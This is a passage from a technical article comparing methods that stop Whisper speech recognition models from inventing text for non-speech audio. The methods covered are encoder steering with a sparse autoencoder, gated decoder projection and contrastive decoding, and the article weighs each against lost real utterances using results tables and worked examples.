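Changing layer 32 alone looks like the better choice, although the paper's abstract reports the last row. Changing the second layer as well lowers the overall hallucination rate by less than two percentage points and does much more damage to speech recognition. It helps only on UrbanSound8K, where the rate falls from 30.68% to 19.88%. On WHAM! and FSD50K, the rate is higher with both layers changed than with one.

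Part of the damage to Chinese recognition comes from the autoencoder. When the researchers passed large-v3's activations through it without changing any features, the error rate on AISHELL-1 rose from 10.54% to 21.05%, averaged over the layers. They suggest that the autoencoder rebuilds Chinese speech badly because its training data contained none. Training it on more languages might avoid this part of the damage. The steering probably does further harm, since most of the steered versions in the table have error rates well above 21%.

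The strength of the change matters as much as its location. *AudioSAE* reports the first experiment of this kind, on Whisper small. A moderate strength cut the share of noise clips with a no-speech probability below 0.5 from 37% to 11% and raised the WER only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength cut the share to 3% or less on each noise collection but raised the WER to 98.4%.

Aparin and colleagues define a measure of how much speech the filter wrongly discards, but they do not report it for the steered models. Their test set also includes 1,104 FSD50K clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds, about 4% of the total, and text may be the right output for some of them.

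### Removing a direction from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder, and removed directions from its activations instead of adding anything. They took 1,200 clips from ESC-50 and paired the activations of clips with invented text and correctly empty ones. Each pair gives one row of a difference matrix:

row i = (activation of the i-th clip with text) − (activation of the i-th empty clip)

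Large-v3 wrote text for 41.92% of these clips, which would give about 503 rows of 1,280 numbers each. A singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the rows extend furthest overall, then the direction at right angles to it along which they extend furthest, and so on. The researchers kept the first four directions as the rows of a matrix B.

While the decoder runs, the software subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along these directions:

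h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

If B is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), and α = 1, then the activation h = (2, 1) gives hBᵀ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which measures how far h extends along B. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). A second activation, (1.1, −0.2), extends only 0.5 along B, but it also becomes (0.8, −0.6). The projection makes the two activations identical, so later layers must process them the same way. Activation steering would have shifted both by the same amount, so they would have remained different.

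The decomposition finds large differences between the paired clips regardless of their sign, so these directions may not concern invented text. For example, if the clip with text is much louder in half the pairs and much quieter in the rest, loudness could still come out as a main direction. The paper does not include a comparison with randomly drawn pairs or random directions, which would show how much the sorting into two groups contributes.

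The best layer to change in large-v3 was the 28th of the decoder's 32, while changes in early layers had little effect. The 28th is among the late layers that Jasiński and colleagues found least useful for detecting invented text in speech, so the best layers for detecting such text are not necessarily the best for suppressing it.

### The gate and its price

The projection raises the no-speech probability on noise. The decoder still produces text, but Whisper's filter discards it if that probability is above 0.6. The projection can also raise the probability for real speech, so the researchers added a gate. Whisper first transcribes the clip normally, and the software applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

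These are the results for large-v3:

| Measure | Unchanged | Gated projection | Projection always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 clips with text | 44.25% | 8.38% | 1.50% |
| UrbanSound8K clips with text | 76.08% | 2.74% | 0.87% |
| FSD50K clips with text | 21.35% | 1.15% | 0.18% |
| WER, easier LibriSpeech set | 4.06% | 6.17% | 12.95% |
| WER, harder set | 5.87% | 6.57% | 13.13% |
| False rejection, easier set | 0.04% | 2.86% | 10.50% |
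| False rejection, harder set | 0.00% | 1.40% | 11.47% |

The unchanged rate for FSD50K is the doubtful figure discussed earlier. The UrbanSound8K result is more convincing because the directions came from ESC-50 and the researchers did not adjust them for city noise.

Most of the extra word errors probably come from discarded clips rather than worse transcription. Every word in a discarded clip counts as an error. With the gate on, false rejection on the easier set rises by 2.8 percentage points and WER by 2.1, as expected if the discarded clips are somewhat shorter than average.

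The gate has to be set very precisely. On the clips used for choosing the settings, the results for large-v3 were as follows:

| Gate | Noise clips with text | WER on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 41.9% | 3.96% |
| 0.15 | 30.8% | 4.25% |
| 0.10 | 23.9% | 4.34% |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 5.32% |
| 0.03 | 2.2% | 6.96% |

Lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 stopped Whisper from producing text for about 190 of the 1,200 clips. These clips all had no-speech probabilities between the two values, so much of the benefit could disappear if Whisper's probabilities shifted modestly on another kind of recording.

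### Is the projection worth its losses?

For the medium model, the paper's figures allow a comparison with simply lowering the no-speech threshold. The table applies them to the call centre from the first section, with 500 clips a day without speech and 9,500 with speech:

| System | Threshold | Hallucination rate | False rejection rate | Invented transcripts per day | Lost utterances per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
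| Unchanged | 0.6 | 29.49% | 0.14% | 147 | 13 |
| Unchanged | 0.4 | 13.08% | 0.80% | 65 | 76 |
| Gated projection | 0.7 | 7.85% | 4.76% | 39 | 452 |
| Gated projection | 0.6 | 5.09% | 7.03% | 25 | 668 |

Compared with the lower threshold, the projection at 0.6 prevents 40 more inventions but loses 592 more utterances, or about 15 for each additional invention prevented. That would make sense only if an invented sentence is far more harmful than a missing one, or if nearly all the recordings are silent.

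The trade-off is better for large-v3. Based on the paper's averages, the gated projection would cut its invented transcripts from 236 to 20 a day but raise its lost utterances from about 2 to 202. However, WhisperX produced text for an average of 5.24% of the noise clips, only slightly more than the projection's 4.09%, and rejected none of the speech clips.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain clips for a second transcription or a human check instead of deleting them. In the call centre, that would mean checking the roughly 200 utterances that large-v3 would otherwise lose and most of the 500 noise clips.

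Using two layers of the medium model's decoder lowered the rate on ESC-50 from 2.75% to 0.13%, but raised false rejection on the easier LibriSpeech set from 4.07% to 11.07%.

The encoder and decoder methods cannot be ranked by their published rates because each paper counts differently. For large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, the best rates are 19.88% for the sparse autoencoder, 2.74% for the gated projection and 15.51% for the retrained Calm-Whisper. The sparse autoencoder's rates would be the same or lower under the stricter filter that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala use.

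### Computing costs and serving software

Neither method needs much extra computation to make the change itself. The sparse autoencoder for large-v3 has about 26 million weights in its two matrices, compared with about 20 million in each of the encoder's 32 layers. Using it at one layer therefore adds roughly 4% to the encoder's computation.

The projection involves only four directions, but the gate requires a second decoding pass for every clip at or above 0.05. The encoder's output does not change, so software could reuse it. The paper gives no timings, but few clips would need the second pass in a recording full of speech, while the decoder would do nearly twice the work on a mostly silent one.

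Both methods also need access to the model's internal vectors and still depend on Whisper's filter to delete the text. On serving software without that filter, such as the vLLM program that Zolkepli describes, a developer would have to add both the filter and access to the vectors.

Plain activation steering is easier to install, because adding the same vector at every moment is equivalent to changing the constants that the layer already adds to its output. A developer could save this change in the model file, so the distinction between retraining and intervening at run time is less sharp than it seems. However, this easiest method also worked worst on large-v3.

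### Subtracting what the model would write for silence

Contrastive decoding changes the scores of the next token instead of the activations. Ahn, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-CD*, ran Whisper on the real recording and on three altered versions of it. In one they added noise, in another they replaced the sound with silence, and in the third they shifted it by seven seconds. With a single altered version, the new score for each token is

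new score = (1 + α) × score for the real recording − α × score for the altered one

The aim is to penalise tokens that Whisper favours whatever it is given. Whether this stops invented text depends on what Whisper would do with silence. In the earlier fan example, "thank" narrowly beat the end token. Here are two invented possibilities, with α = 1:

| Scores | "thank" | End token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
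| Fan | 2.00 | 1.85 | Writes "thank" |
| Silence, if it also triggers text | 2.50 | 1.50 | |
| Fan after subtraction | 1.50 | 2.20 | Writes nothing |
| Silence, if Whisper handles it correctly | 1.00 | 2.50 | |
| Fan after subtraction | 3.00 | 1.20 | Writes "thank" |

In the second case the subtraction makes matters worse, because it lowers the score of the end token, which is the correct output for silence. This may apply to Whisper medium, which wrote nothing for silent clips in the test of fifteen recognisers. If the real recording is itself digital silence, the two sets of scores are the same and the subtraction changes nothing.

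Ahn and colleagues tested the full method only on long recordings with speech. With the turbo version, it lowered the WER from 38.75% to 14.43% on CORAAL, a collection of interviews, and from 12.93% to 10.11% on TED talks. Using silence as the only altered version raised the WER on the TED talks to 21.62%. They had switched off Whisper's repeated attempts and supplied the earlier text as context, which makes loops more likely, so the method may bring less improvement when used with Whisper's normal software.

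The four versions run in parallel, and turbo's speed fell only from 168.9 to 144.2 tokens per second on a large graphics processor that handled one recording at a time. A server that already processes many recordings at once would have less spare capacity for the extra work. Large-v3 took less total time, because it produced fewer long loops.

Similar methods exist for systems built on language models, but their tests leave the same gap. *TAD* (2026) subtracts the scores for silence to stop audio models from wrongly confirming that a sound is present. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* considers only tokens at least 55% as probable as the most probable one, and picks the token that best fits the sound. It targets failures on speech, such as the unwanted translation described earlier. Of the 3,997 failures that it changed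 enough to pass an automatic check, 28.8% became faithful transcripts and 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors.

### Is the fault in the encoder or the decoder?

Aparin and colleagues take the success of their encoder method as a sign that the decoder is not solely responsible for invented text. The encoder's vectors do differ between clips that trigger invented text and clips that do not. But the decoder works from the encoder's output, so changing either part can stop the invented text, whichever part is at fault.

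Suppose the encoder gives a clip a "speech-like" value of 2, the decoder multiplies it by 1.5, and the system writes text if the result is above 2. The result is 3, so the system writes text. Halving either the encoder's value or the decoder's multiplier lowers the result to 1.5 and stops the text, so we can't tell from the fix which of the two was wrong.

*Beyond Transcription* found this overlap in Whisper itself. The researchers recorded sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" in place of the expected "white rice". Large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 of 700 cases. The researchers then replaced activations in one part of the network at a time with activations from white noise. At least one replacement in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and at least one in the decoder did so in 126. In total, 136 errors could be corrected this way,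 and for 120 of them a replacement in the encoder and a replacement in the decoder each worked on its own.

Another test in the same paper suggests that the decoder can write nothing when the encoder gives it little information. The researchers skipped the encoder's upper layers and passed the unfinished vectors for spoken sentences directly to the decoder. With vectors from roughly the first 22 layers, the decoder mostly wrote nothing or only punctuation. With vectors from somewhat later layers, it sometimes began correctly and then added words that were never spoken. A sentence that starts "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The input was half-processed speech rather than noise, but the test shows that the encoder's output can determine whether the decoder writes any words.

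The decoder seems to have information about whether anyone spoke. The linear rule mentioned earlier correctly classified every test clip as speech or non-speech at decoder layers 10 to 28. This evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds because the rule used the activation at the last token, after Whisper had written its text. That activation may also reflect the text, and a stock phrase is easy to tell from a sentence in an audiobook.

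Loops may have a different source from stock phrases. In 102 recordings prone to loops, *Beyond Transcription* traced most of the repetition to cross-attention, the part of the decoder that collects information from the encoder. Replacing its output at layer 23 with output from a normal recording stopped 76% of the loops, and changing a single head at layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changes to self-attention, which uses the text already written, had no measurable effect. But Wang and colleagues switched off and retrained self-attention heads to make Whisper invent less text from city noise, so a repair for one kind of invented text may not work for the other.
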